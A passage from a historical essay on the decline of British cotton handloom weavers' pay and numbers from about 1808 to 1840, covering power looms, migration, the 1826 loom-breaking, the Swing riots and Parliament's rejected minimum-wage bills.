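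It was almost as easy to become an employer. Philip Halliwell told a committee that a man needed only a winding machine, a warping mill and some yarn on credit to start. He had to sell his cloth every week to stay in business, so he took whatever price he could get and cut his weavers' rates to match. Cunningham also chiefly blamed these small masters for the falling rates, and noted that many larger employers would have accepted a legal minimum.

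The entry of new weavers explains why weavers' high pay did not last, but not why it fell so far. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, a farm labourer earned about 19 pence a day, or 115 pence for six days' work, so a loom that brought in 240 pence a week would have roughly doubled his pay. By the 1820s, a farm labourer in steady work earned about 133 pence a week, while the average weaver earned 99 or less. The comparison is rough, since some weavers were women and children, but a labourer with regular work no longer had much reason to learn to weave. Newcomers with worse alternatives, such as migrants from Ireland, could have pushed pay lower still. Allen quotes an author who recalled that a man in Ireland would work at a handloom for a shilling a day, or 72 pence a week.

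The end of the wars is another possible cause, and it fits the timing of the steepest fall in wages. Cunningham argues that peace helped spinners but not weavers, because mills exported their yarn to Germany and German weavers turned it into cloth. Schulze-Gaevernitz considers this the main cause. Food was cheaper on the Continent, so weavers there could work for less, and English weavers had to match them. But the number of hand weavers in Britain kept rising until 1820, so the yarn exports seem to have lowered their pay without taking away most of their work.

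The timing also fits a series of slumps. According to the Commissioners, employers cut rates most in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. The Colne family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 24 in 1817, rose to 29 in 1818 and fell to 23 by 1820. They later dropped from 19 shillings in 1825 to 12 in 1826. But a slump alone should lower earnings only temporarily, and the recoveries of 1818, 1821 and 1827 all left earnings below their earlier level. The trade as a whole was not shrinking either, since imports of raw cotton rose by half between 1815 and 1820.

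When the rate fell, Cunningham writes, weavers worked longer hours to make up the lost income. This may help to explain why rates did not recover. A weaver whose rate drops by a fifth has to make a quarter more cloth to earn the same amount. If thousands of weavers do this at once, the extra cloth pushes the price down again.

The historian E. P. Thompson put more emphasis on power. Acemoglu and Johnson, who draw on his work, stress that weavers could not legally bargain together, while factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had left another mill. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. But weavers had also lacked votes and bargaining rights in the 1790s, when many were doing well, so the lack of these rights cannot explain why their pay began to fall. It does help explain why employers who cut rates in a bad year did not have to restore them in a good one.

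### What the power loom did after 1815

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation, the power loom, fits the years after 1815 better. But even in 1820 power looms could do only about a quarter as much work as all the handlooms. They are unlikely to have caused most of a 40 per cent fall in pay in five years, when the supply of cotton was also growing quickly.

The labour historian E. H. Hunt dated the decisive fall in wages to the effective mechanisation of weaving after 1820. Wood's averages do not fit this well, because a hand weaver's weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820. Allen's figures fit Hunt's dating better. A good weaver of printing cloth still earned more than a building labourer until about 1817, and Allen places the collapse in the 1820s. Printing cloth was also one of the fabrics that improved power looms could make by then,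 so its weavers had to compete with the machines earlier than weavers in Bolton did.

The periods before and after power looms affected hand weavers are easiest to separate in Oldham, where Chapman reports that the effect began in 1818 or 1820. A hand weaver there earned 13s 9d for a 63-hour week in 1814 and 6s 6d in 1817, a fall of 53 per cent with hardly any competition from machines. Pay recovered to 9s 6d by 1823 and stayed there for another year. At about that time, a local diarist complained that factories now wove everything that a power loom could make. By 1833 pay had fallen to 4s 6d, again by 53 per cent, and afterwards it recovered by no more than a few pence.

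The power loom may therefore have affected pay mainly by preventing a recovery. Weavers' pay might otherwise have settled near that of a labourer, as it had in the late 1780s, but any rise in hand weavers' rates gave employers a reason to install more power looms. Maxwell told the Commons in 1835 that when rising food prices pushed wages up, manufacturers brought in machinery to avoid paying the higher wages.

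The link between power looms and the number of weavers is much closer. In the 1820s, cloth sales grew enough that there was still work for about as many hand weavers as before. But the number of power looms doubled between 1829 and 1835, and in Wood's series more than 50,000 hand weavers left the trade between 1831 and 1835.

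## Why many weavers stayed, and where others went

The number of hand weavers started to fall more than ten years after their average pay had halved. While the total held steady, new weavers were replacing those who died or retired. If weavers worked for 40 years and the trade had equal numbers of every age, about 6,000 of the 240,000 would have died or retired each year, and some 66,000 people would have had to take up weaving between 1820 and 1831 to keep the total level. Wood's 240,000 was a rough estimate, so the number of recruits could have been well above or below this. Explaining the slow decline therefore means explaining both why people kept entering a trade that paid so badly and why those already in it did not leave sooner.

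### Newcomers to a falling trade

As early as 1811, a French traveller thought Britain had too many weavers. In his opinion, the only remedy was for "a less number of young men to take to the loom" (quoted in Tilly 1994, *Connections*). Many of the recruits were probably weavers' children, since they could learn at home.

Others came from Ireland. Williams, in *Irish in the East Cheshire Silk Industry 1851-1861*, writes that the decline of the Irish textile industry early in the century sent a "swarm" of handloom weavers to Britain. By the end of the Napoleonic Wars they accounted for a considerable part of the cost of poverty in Manchester, and their numbers in the manufacturing districts grew for another twenty years. Pay that put off an English weaver's son could still attract someone who had lost the same work in Ireland. According to Hansard, the MP Charles Hindley told the Commons in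 December 1837 that Irish competition had brought Manchester's weavers almost as low as the Irish themselves, though he added that the Irish had every right to come.

Some Dublin silk weavers moved to England to find work but kept their trade. After 1826, public subscriptions helped them settle in the textile towns of Macclesfield and Congleton, in Cheshire. In the 1851 census of Macclesfield, Williams found 27 weavers among the household heads born in Dublin, whose families had hardly anyone working outside silk. Among household heads from the rest of Ireland, 39 were weavers and 118 were farm labourers.

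### Whether there was other work

Acemoglu and Johnson connect the fall in weavers' pay with their lack of other options for work. In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration reported, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, that most or all ordinary occupations already had too many workers. The committee was writing just after a severe slump, when this would have been true of many trades.

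The mills were the most obvious alternative. Cotton factories employed 90,000 more people in 1847 than in 1831, but the number of hand weavers fell by 187,000 over the same period. Even if hand weavers had taken every additional factory job, more than half of those who left the trade would have had to find other work or stop working.

Tilly also writes that the power loom created jobs mainly for women and children, and that men changed occupation less often, partly because some districts had few jobs that employers would give to men. In Allen's model mill, 100 power looms needed about 50 weavers, most of them women, who earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818. Apart from overseers and the people who prepared the yarn, the mill employed a bookkeeper, an engineer, three mechanics, four warehousemen, a watchman, a sweeper and someone to make the paste for the warps. Even if men held all twelve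 of these posts, these were few compared with the work the mill took away. Guest estimated that 100 power looms of 1823 could weave as much as 175 of the best hand weavers.

Eleven shillings was a third more than the average hand weaver earned in 1820, so both women and men had good reason to leave the handloom for a weaving mill. But men had much less chance of getting a place in one.

Some weavers did try to get factory work, but Hindley told the Commons that they applied "in vain", both for themselves and for their families. Meanwhile Muggeridge and Baker, two agents of the government's Poor Law Commission, were arranging contracts for farm labourers to work in the same mills. The Commission was moving families north from farming districts in southern England where there was too little work. Hindley was arguing the weavers' case and did not say how many the mills had turned away. But if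 he was right, mill owners had vacancies and filled them with people who had never worked in textiles.

The same scheme helps to explain why weavers did not become farm labourers, even though by the 1820s steady farm work paid more than handloom weaving did on average. Workers can benefit from higher pay in another occupation only if they can get a job in it. A government that was paying agents to move labourers off the land evidently thought that farming already had too many workers. Another MP, Sir Eardley Wilmot, told the Commons that weavers were "quite unfit for agricultural labour".

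Weavers who found work outside textiles were unlikely to lose it to another machine soon afterwards, because machines did not yet threaten most other occupations. According to *The Last Shift* (Timmins, 1993), no more than one in five British workers was in a "revolutionized" industry by 1841, and even in Lancashire the share was under 40 per cent.

Timmins connects the start of the decline in cotton hand weaving with an upturn in trade in the mid-1830s. This supports the view that weavers had stayed at their looms because they lacked other work. An upturn usually brings hand weavers more work too, so those who stayed because they loved the trade would have had less reason to leave. But mill owners were also installing power looms very quickly in those years, so it is hard to separate the effect of the looms from that of new jobs elsewhere.

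Weavers who lacked alternatives mostly faced low pay, and less often had no work at all. In 1837 John Fielden, the MP for Oldham, gave the Commons the results of a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester. They had 1,740 looms at work, and each loom brought in an average of about 3s 10d a week. Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, replied with official returns from one of the town's four districts, where the number of families out of work had dropped from 275 in August to 76 in mid-December. He thought these figures contradicted the weavers' petition, but both could be correct, because a hand weaver could nearly always find some work by accepting a low enough rate. A count of the unemployed would then miss most of the distress.

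### Independence and the hope of better times

Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, put more weight on what the weavers wanted. He wrote that the hand weaver "clung to his liberty", meaning control over his hours and habits, and was very reluctant to look for other work. Turner, in *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*, describes the typical weaver of east Lancashire as an independent artisan who owned or rented his loom and decided when to work. In the 1837 debate the MP Philip Howard argued that hand weavers were better off than power-loom weavers in having this freedom.

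By then the freedom was worth much less than in the golden age. Fielden said that hand weavers worked 12 to 15 hours a day and still could not support themselves. A weaver in that position could choose when to start but had little choice about how long to work.

Some weavers gave up the independence of working at home for sheds equipped with dandy-looms, an improved type of handloom. They accepted regular hours and close supervision there because they hoped to earn more. *Through Eyes in the Storm* (Galbi 1996) describes one of them, Mary Hootton, a weaver in Wigan whom a factory commissioner questioned in 1833. But in about 1831 she earned only 5 shillings a week, roughly the same as other hand weavers.

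Cunningham's explanation is hard to test, because a weaver who would have refused a factory job looks the same in the records as one who was never offered one. It probably applies best to men who could have gone into a mill and chose not to, but it cannot explain the weavers Hindley described, who had asked for factory work.

Hope of recovery explains why weavers stayed in the early years better than it explains why they stayed later. The Emigration Committee noted that the cotton trade had for some time grown fast enough to absorb nearly everyone the power loom put out of work. Earnings had also risen a little after several slumps. A weaver in 1818 could therefore reasonably expect better times. By 1827 the Manufacturers' Relief Committee, which was distributing aid in the distressed districts, saw little hope that a revival of trade would bring the work back. The Open University's *‘Alas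 Poor Weavers’* concludes that the depression of 1825 to 1827 broke up the weavers' way of life in east Lancashire, which never fully recovered. Yet the number of weavers did not begin to fall for several more years.

Waiting out a slump made more sense in trades that a weaver could not easily return to. In 1832 a silk weaver in Macclesfield feared that if weavers became labourers, their hands would become unfit to handle silk. Williams cites a journalist's finding from 1849 that a man on a patterned-silk loom could make 35 shillings a week when trade was good, but that months without work brought his average down to 10 or 11. If he took a labouring job during a slump and ruined his hands, he could not go back to earning 35 shillings a week when trade recovered.

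Some weavers of rougher cloth wove for only part of the year. Murray (1976), in *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850*, reports an estimate that ordinary linen weaving in eastern Scotland employed 17,000 people in the summer of 1838 and 22,000 or 23,000 in the winter. About a quarter of the winter weavers therefore stopped weaving in the summer, presumably for farm work or other outdoor jobs that were available only in season.

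Renting land also kept some weavers in place. The Emigration Committee distinguished weavers in the manufacturing towns from those in hamlets and isolated houses, many of whom rented a few acres. The rents were high, and these families relied on weaving to help pay them. A family could not easily stop weaving or move to a factory town without losing its farm. When piece rates fell, the family could also fall behind on the rent. The Committee thought the slump had been especially hard on these rural weavers and wanted Parliament to help them first.

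### The old stayed and the young left

In 1840 W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner who had investigated handloom weaving, believed that young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade. He felt sorriest for the old, many of whom had "lived on in hope of better times" until their sight and strength failed. Their children had married and moved away, and they had nobody to help them at the loom.

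Hickson was giving an impression and had not counted anyone, but the speed of the decline supports what he said about the young. Suppose again that weavers worked for 40 years and that the trade had equal numbers of every age. If nobody had entered it after 1831, age alone would have removed 40 per cent of the weavers by 1847. In Wood's figures, the number fell by 78 per cent. On these assumptions, about 90,000 people either died or gave up hand weaving before the end of their working lives. The figure would be smaller if the weavers of 1831 were mostly old, and larger if people were still joining. Either way, it is hard to believe that the trade shrank only because old weavers died and nobody replaced them.

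Older weavers had less to gain from leaving. Suppose changing trades cost a weaver £10 in moving expenses and lost earnings, and the new job paid 2 shillings a week more. He would need 100 weeks to recover the money. A weaver of 25 would then have decades of higher pay ahead, while one of 65 might not be able to work for another 100 weeks, even if an employer hired him.

Many families left the trade one member at a time, starting with the children. Mary Hootton sent her only child, Ellen, to a spinning mill at the age of seven or eight. Ellen earned nothing for the first twenty weeks while she learned the work. She then got 10½d a week for minding half of one side of a spinning machine, and eventually 2s 7½d for a side and a half. Over the same two years or so, Mary's pay fell from 5 shillings to 3. Ellen's highest wage more than made up for the loss, and other girls who managed two sides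 made 3s 6d, which was more than Mary's reduced pay.

The work was hard on Ellen, who ran away many times. On weekdays she was at the mill from half past five in the morning until eight at night, with an hour and a half for meals. The Hoottons' case was not typical, because Mary was raising Ellen alone and the commissioner was investigating how the mill's overlooker had punished the girl. But the wages help explain why a weaver might send a child to a mill even after seeing what the work was like.

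Another commissioner reported in 1840 that in most cases a weaver's wife and children contributed "very materially to their own support". Tilly, drawing on research by Bythell, John Lyons and others, argues that households with some members in a mill and others at the loom could support themselves better than households that relied on the loom alone. These mixed households probably slowed the decline of handloom weaving at first. A father whose daughters earned factory wages could stay at his loom even when his own pay was too low to live on, and if he moved away to look for labouring work, the family might lose the daughters' wages. In the longer run mixed households sped up the decline, because children who went to the mill did not become hand weavers. Tilly writes that men eventually followed their wives and children, first into the spinning mills and later into the weaving factories.

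Lancashire families could do this because the mills were nearby. Tilly compares them with weavers in India, where British yarn and cloth took much of the market but the new factory jobs were in England. Indian women who lost their spinning work turned mostly to farm labour, which paid less. Many Indian weavers kept working by cutting their prices, and 5.8 million people there still wove by hand in 1901. In the Caux, a rural part of Normandy, power-loom factories near Rouen did not put the country weavers out of business until the 1860s. Some of those weavers went back to farming, and others moved to the cities.

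### Cloth that stayed on handlooms

A weaver could also leave plain cotton without leaving the handloom. Dunfermline in eastern Scotland specialised in damask, a patterned linen for tablecloths and napkins. Murray gives these counts of handlooms in the town and its neighbourhood:

| Year | Handlooms |
|---|---|
| 1813 | 1,000 |
| 1818 | 1,650 |
| 1831 | 3,120 |
| 1837 | 3,700 |

The number more than tripled while cotton weavers' pay was collapsing. Scotland had 84,560 working handlooms in 1838, and little more than half of them wove cotton. In Middleton, near Manchester, a visitor whose account Aspin edited found that nearly everyone was a silk handloom weaver working at home. Wood's figures cover only cotton, so a weaver who switched to silk would appear in them as having left, despite still doing much the same work on the same kind of loom.

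Timmins lists the type of fabric they wove and their families' other income among the main reasons hand weavers survived into the mid-Victorian period. But fancy cloth did not always remain limited to the most skilled weavers. In 1833 the Jacquard loom, which raised the warp threads for a pattern automatically, arrived in Macclesfield and Congleton. Williams writes that it opened the "fashion" trade to semi-skilled weavers who had previously handled only the coarsest silks. The most skilled weavers now had to compete with them, even though the work was still done by hand.

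Other cloth stayed on handlooms only because weavers' wages were so low. J. C. Symons, who investigated the trade in southern Scotland, reported in 1839 that power looms could already weave many fabrics that were still woven by hand only because of "the exceedingly low rate of wages". This may be why Glasgow's manufacturers employed almost as many handlooms in 1831 (31,990) as in 1819 (32,000), even though most of them probably wove cotton, the fibre in which power looms had advanced furthest.

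According to Allen, manufacturers in Ulster still had their linen woven by hand in the 1840s because labour was cheap. They must have known about power looms, since Ulster had close links with Britain, and the looms needed only small changes to weave linen. The Famine then killed or drove out a large part of the Irish population. Wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread quickly.

### The plan to send weavers to North America

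The Emigration Committee of 1827 proposed to reduce the number of weavers by helping them emigrate. It supported the new machinery, but it doubted that the weavers could find other work in Britain and thought that temporary aid would bring only temporary relief. The Manufacturers' Relief Committee agreed and offered £25,000 towards emigration if another £50,000 could be found. The Emigration Committee calculated that £75,000 would pay to take more than 1,200 families, or between 6,000 and 7,000 people, to Britain's North American colonies, feed them and settle them on land.

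That came to about £62 a family. At the average pay of 1830, a family with two looms would have needed nearly two years to earn that much, so hardly any could have paid for such a move themselves. The plan depended on the other £50,000, and Parliament does not appear to have granted it. Ten years later Fielden complained that the weavers had received "no redress whatever" since Parliament took up their case in the early 1830s.

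The plan was also small compared with the trade. The families in Fielden's Manchester survey averaged two looms each. If the emigrant families had been similar, the 1,200 of them would have included about 2,400 weavers, or 1 per cent of the total. Between 1831 and 1835 the trade lost that many people about every ten weeks without any scheme. Moving all 240,000 weavers and their families would have cost about £7.5 million at the same rate.

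Emigration might have helped the families who left a great deal, but it would have done little for those who stayed, at least while new weavers were still arriving. At the rate of 6,000 recruits a year estimated above, newcomers could have replaced the emigrants in about five months. A scheme big enough to make weavers scarce might have raised their pay for a while, but employers would then have had the same reason to buy power looms as Ulster's linen manufacturers had after the Famine.

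## Weavers' protests and Parliament's response

Cotton weavers were already asking Parliament for a legal minimum wage in 1808, when hardly any power looms existed, and were still asking in 1837, when Britain had more than 100,000. Parliament never granted one. Between those years, weavers also went on strike, marched for parliamentary reform and destroyed over 1,100 power looms.

### Petitions and strikes, 1808 to 1819

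In May 1808 George Rose, a minister, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill setting minimum piece rates for weaving cotton. According to Hansard, he admitted that he did not believe in the principle. He said he was acting because the weavers wanted the bill and their employers consented to it.

No speaker mentioned the power loom. Davies Giddy argued that wages had once been too high and drawn too many people into weaving, and that a minimum wage would encourage parents to put even more children to work as weavers. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Spencer Perceval, said the bill would create no extra work and employers would keep only their best weavers. Others blamed the loss of foreign markets during the war with France. Rose withdrew his motion the same day.

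Employers disagreed about the bill. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer whose son later became prime minister, told the House that few of them supported it. But Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a witness from Bolton who said that the leading manufacturers there generally wanted a minimum. Without one, a rival who paid 9 shillings for work could undersell an employer who paid 10. Voluntary agreements gave little protection. Hansard describes one that masters in the ribbon trade made in 1816, which collapsed after one master and then another ignored it.

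Weavers petitioned again in 1809 and 1811. A committee rejected all the proposals in the 1811 petitions, including limits on the number of workers and grants of public money. Its report, printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, called such grants "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose" and warned that they would raise unlimited expectations. Hansard records that when the Commons discussed the report, Giddy said people whose trade fell into disuse could only accept lower prices or find other work. Around Manchester, 25,400 people had received parish relief that year.

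The weavers then discovered that a law of 1563 allowed magistrates to set wages. In 1812 they asked the Lancashire magistrates to use it, and Parliament responded by repealing the wage clauses in 1813. After a long and expensive case, Scotland's highest civil court recognised a list of weavers' rates as legal, but magistrates would not enforce it. Cunningham points out in *The Industrial Revolution* that the weavers' attitude was "strictly conservative", since they only wanted the authorities to apply existing law.

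Workers could not legally bargain together over pay until 1824, but weavers went on strike in 1808 and 1818, according to the Open University. The 1808 strike began within days of Rose backing down, and soldiers killed a man while breaking up a mass meeting in Manchester. Neither strike stopped pay from falling for long, and the small recovery of 1818 was over by 1820.

Handloom weavers were poorly placed to strike. They were most desperate in slumps, when merchants had unsold cloth and could wait. Anyone with a loom at home could also secretly take work during a strike, because strikers could not watch thousands of cottages.

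Many weavers turned to politics. On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people, many of them weavers, met at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. In what became known as Peterloo, cavalry rode into the crowd to arrest the speakers, killing at least 15 people and injuring hundreds. Weavers had petitioned for a decade, mostly without a vote, and had good reason to think that a different Parliament might treat them better, though the meeting itself was not about looms or piece rates.

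### The loom-breaking of April 1826

A banking crisis in December 1825 started a severe slump. In Bolton, 1,500 of the town's 6,000 handloom weavers had no work in 1826, and another 1,500 had half their usual amount. In early April, William Huskisson, the President of the Board of Trade, wrote to the Home Secretary that food was short, especially the potatoes and oats that the poorest people ate (letter quoted in Walsh, 1994, *The Lancashire “Rising” of 1826*). He wanted the government to relax the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, but it did not act. The Open University reports that bread and cheese doubled in price.

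On 24 April more than 1,000 people gathered on a hill near Accrington. *Giving dignity to the dead* (Scott and Hurst) reports that the crowd destroyed 415 power looms at seven mills that day and another 158 the next day. The protests spread to Yorkshire and lasted until 3 May. *The Weavers' Uprising and Chatterton Massacre* (Scott, 2026) puts the total at over 1,100 looms in 38 mills. These counts are unusually reliable because officials recorded each destroyed loom so that its owner could claim compensation.

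The crowds meant to break power looms without harming people or other property. On 26 April, soldiers met some 3,000 of them at a mill in Chatterton and fired about 600 bullets over 15 minutes, killing at least six people. The Open University's *Chatterton, April 1826* describes two of the dead who had taken no part, a woman waiting for a coach and a man who had spent the morning helping a mill owner protect his looms.

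Only two of the six dead were handloom weavers. The others included a blacksmith and a man who worked in a fulling mill, where cloth was cleaned and thickened. James Chambers, a farmer of about 55 who was one of the leaders, reportedly asked the soldiers whether everyone was to be "clamed", a dialect word for starved. These details support Walsh's argument that the rising was about more than new machinery. But the hungry crowds walked for miles across the moors to find power looms, when they could have attacked food shops or grain stores.

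At Lancaster that August, 53 men and 12 women stood trial and 41 of them were sentenced to death, according to Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots*. A contemporary broadside in the National Library of Scotland gives the number of death sentences as 42. The judge acknowledged the distress but said that individuals could not "carve their own relief". But nobody was hanged. Ten people had their sentences changed to transportation for life, and most of the others went to prison. Two of the ten, including Chambers, died in 1827 before sailing for Australia.

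The destruction hardly slowed the spread of power looms. Lancaster Castle puts the damage at £16,000, or less than £15 a loom. Britain added about 41,000 power looms between 1820 and 1829, and at that average rate manufacturers could replace the 1,100 destroyed looms in three months. Some local manufacturers tried to agree on a minimum wage after the riots, but the government would not enforce it. The Home Secretary, Peel's son Robert, wanted charities to give the rioters nothing.

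The Luddite movement had ended ten years before these weavers' protests and mostly involved other trades, though people often call the weavers Luddites. It began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among stocking knitters, who smashed wide knitting frames belonging to employers who cut rates or sold shoddy goods. In Yorkshire the Luddites were mainly croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth and attacked the machines that were replacing them. The crowds of 1826 marched openly by day, unlike the Luddites, who usually worked in secret, often at night and after sending threatening letters.

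The two groups overlapped in Lancashire, where Luddites burned a power-loom mill at Westhoughton in 1812. In an 1813 petition recorded in Hansard, workers who earned less than the lowest day-labourers said it was no wonder that some of them had joined "those disorders". The National Archives' *The Weavers’ Rising of 1826* calls that rising the most serious industrial sabotage since the Luddite disorders.

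### Testing whether machines cause riots

The power loom's contribution to the rising of 1826 is hard to isolate because power looms were spreading at the same time as the slump and the food shortage. Economists have been able to separate such causes for the Captain Swing riots, which farm labourers began in 1830. The riots were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties by 1832. Labourers burned barns and broke threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five.

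Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, matched records of riots in 9,674 parishes to the locations of threshing machines. They located the machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

That comparison could be misleading, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers preferred to grow it on light soils because British clay was hard to work. A parish with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then any difference in rioting between parishes with light and heavy soils would be due to the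 machines.

By this method, each additional recorded machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, when the average parish had 0.3. That is too large to take literally, probably mainly because the records omit most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine would represent nine real ones, and each real machine would have led to about 0.7 more riots.

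The method also fails if wheat-growing parishes had other reasons to riot in 1830, such as suffering more from that year's poor harvest. But Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light soil had not been more prone to unrest before 1830, and differed little from other parishes in poor relief or in the share of people working on farms.

This is stronger evidence than an account of a single rising, because it shows that machines added to unrest among places that faced the same bad year. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth suggest that this is because labourers near towns could leave for other work. They treat the result as tentative, since it relies on the simple comparison rather than the one based on soil.

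The weavers of 1826 rioted even though they lived among factories. This fits the explanation if protest depends on whether nearby employers will hire displaced workers, since weaving mills mostly hired women and young people.

The riots may also have slowed the adoption of machines. In the working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that areas with Swing riots adopted new technology and took out patents more slowly for decades afterwards, but they left this result out of the published article. In Lancashire, the number of power looms kept growing quickly after the 1826 riots.

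### Poor relief before and after 1834

Parishes had a legal duty to support their poor, and many weavers came to depend on them. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, reprints an 1833 report on the weaving districts. When a weaver had more than two children under ten, the parish commonly topped up the family's earnings to 2 shillings per person, or 1s 6d in some places. Oldham had not paid such allowances in 1824, but by 1833 weavers were the only able-bodied men there who got permanent relief.

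For example, a couple with four young children would have been entitled to 12 shillings a week. If they had two looms that earned 3s 10d each, the average in Manchester in 1837, the parish would have added 4s 4d. Officials based the allowance on what an industrious weaver could earn at current rates, so a weaver who did less work got no extra money. The 1833 report concluded that the system drove weavers to work beyond their strength.

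The allowance protected families from cuts in piece rates, but it also made the cuts easier for employers. If merchants lowered the rate by a tenth, the family in this example would have earned 9d less and the parish would have paid 9d more. Lord Liverpool's government justified refusing state aid in 1826 by arguing that relief would only encourage employers to lower wages. This argument was weaker for cloth that power looms could make, because competition from factories would have pushed down the rate with or without an allowance. Refusing relief would mainly have made weavers poorer.

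Relief could also discourage people from moving, since it depended on having a legal settlement in the parish. Scott and Hurst describe Simeon Wright, a cotton spinner who later helped lead the rising of 1826. In 1822, when his family fell into poverty, officials ordered them back to their home parish, but the order was overturned.

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 was meant to end allowances like these by offering able-bodied people help only inside a workhouse. It followed an inquiry whose findings Nassau Senior presented to the king in the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*. Senior, an economist, later led the inquiry into handloom weaving. Northern towns resisted the new system, and many went on paying relief to people at home, but the threat of the workhouse still frightened weavers. In 1835 an MP read the Commons a statement from a man who had woven for forty years, earned about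 5s 6d a week and expected to need relief under the new law.

### The wage bill of 1835

That MP was John Maxwell, who was asking for leave to bring in another wage bill. A select committee had recommended it. According to Hansard, 25 of the committee's 67 members attended the final vote and 15 were in favour. John Fielden, the MP for Oldham, had drafted the bill, which would have let manufacturers in each district set rates that everyone there had to pay. The aim was to stop the worst employers from undercutting the rest.

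Maxwell said that weavers could not move into other work, because farming had too many workers and trade unions kept newcomers out of other crafts. Another supporter, William Gillon, pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies, and offered to second a grant of the same size to the weavers. Shared among 200,000 cotton weavers, the grant would have given each £100, or about six years' pay.

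John Bowring, a free trader, gave the fullest reply. He argued that if the law set a price of 10 shillings, a starving weaver who could find work only at 9 would take it. Employers could also evade any list of prices by slightly changing the length, width or quality of the cloth. A list agreed between employers and workers in Coventry lasted less than a week. In Lyon, an official tariff for silk weaving broke down almost at once, and the weavers took up arms to defend it.

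For about fifty years, until the Spitalfields Acts were repealed in 1824, magistrates set the wages of London's silk weavers. Rose told the Commons in 1809 that the system was "salutary" (Hansard), but Bowring said it had driven the work away. Before the repeal, weaving a piece of bandana silk cost about 5 shillings in Spitalfields and just over 3 in Manchester. This shows that a legal wage could hold, since Spitalfields rates would otherwise have fallen to Manchester's, but also that employers would move work to avoid paying it.

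Bowring wanted weavers to take jobs in power-loom factories, which were bringing in farm labourers even though weavers were already "half-trained to the work". He also suggested teaching silk weavers to design patterns, and publishing average rates so that weavers knew what others were paid. The House voted 129 to 41 against allowing the bill to be introduced.

### The debate of 1837

Fielden tried again in December 1837. His resolution, recorded in Hansard, called on Parliament either to raise weavers' wages enough to "maintain them comfortably" or to cut the taxes they paid on food and other necessities. He argued that much of the weavers' cloth went to wealthy people who could afford to pay more for it.

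He had little support, even among his allies. Hesketh Fleetwood seconded the motion but did not see how a law could raise wages. Charles Hindley, who voted for it, strongly opposed a fixed rate because he thought manufacturers would stop giving out work when trade was bad. Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, predicted that the weavers themselves would break the law in a slump by offering to work for less.

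Philips and Hindley could not both be right about the same piece of cloth, because a weaver who secretly accepted less than the minimum would keep the work, while one who refused might lose it. The outcome would depend on how well the authorities enforced the law. Enforcement would have been very difficult, because weavers worked in cottages scattered across several counties and neither side would have wanted to report the other. Philips's objection was therefore a good one, but it was about working at home and had little to do with machines.

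Hindley's objection was much stronger where a machine could do the work. Suppose a factory charged 2 shillings to weave a piece of plain calico, and a hand weaver could make two pieces a week. A weaver who matched the factory's price could earn at most 4 shillings a week. A minimum of 3 shillings a piece would raise that to 6 shillings if the weaver kept the work, but a merchant could save a shilling on every piece by sending the yarn to the factory. Stricter enforcement would therefore make the weavers lose their work faster. Bowring had made this point in 1835, when he said a minimum would "give a new premium to the power-loom".

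The objection was weaker for patterned or very fine cloth, which power looms could not yet make well. Suppose a shawl sold for 20 shillings, of which the weaver got 4. Paying the weaver 5 shillings instead would raise the price by 5 per cent. If demand had an elasticity of one, sales would fall by about 5 per cent and the weavers as a group would earn 19 per cent more. Fielden's argument about wealthy customers makes sense here. But many of these goods went abroad, where buyers could choose French or German cloth. If that made the elasticity four, sales would fall by 18 per cent and the weavers' total earnings would rise by only 3 per cent.

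A minimum wage also had a better chance in 1808 than in 1837, because employers had few power looms to turn to and many large manufacturers were willing to accept a minimum. It would still have needed a limit on entry to the trade. Giddy was right that good pay attracted newcomers, and without a limit the work would have been shared among more and more people. A minimum would also have given inventors a stronger reason to improve the power loom. At best, it might have given weavers some years of better pay in which to train their children for other work.

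Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, blamed the distress on the number of weavers and not on machinery, which he said tended to increase the demand for labour. Ricardo had given up that view in 1821. Several other MPs wanted to repeal the Corn Laws. Cheaper food would have helped every weaver without reducing the demand for their cloth, so neither of the main objections to a minimum wage applied to repeal. But Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws until 1846, and by 1847 only 53,000 cotton handloom weavers were left.

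Fielden lost by 73 votes to 11. He had warned that Parliament's refusal to help was leading more people to demand the right to vote. Five months later, reformers published the People's Charter, which demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other changes to elections. Many handloom weavers joined its supporters, the Chartists. Parliament rejected the Chartists' mass petitions in 1839 and 1842. During the slump of 1842, cotton workers in Preston struck against wage cuts of more than a quarter and also demanded the Charter.

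### The Royal Commission of 1837 to 1841

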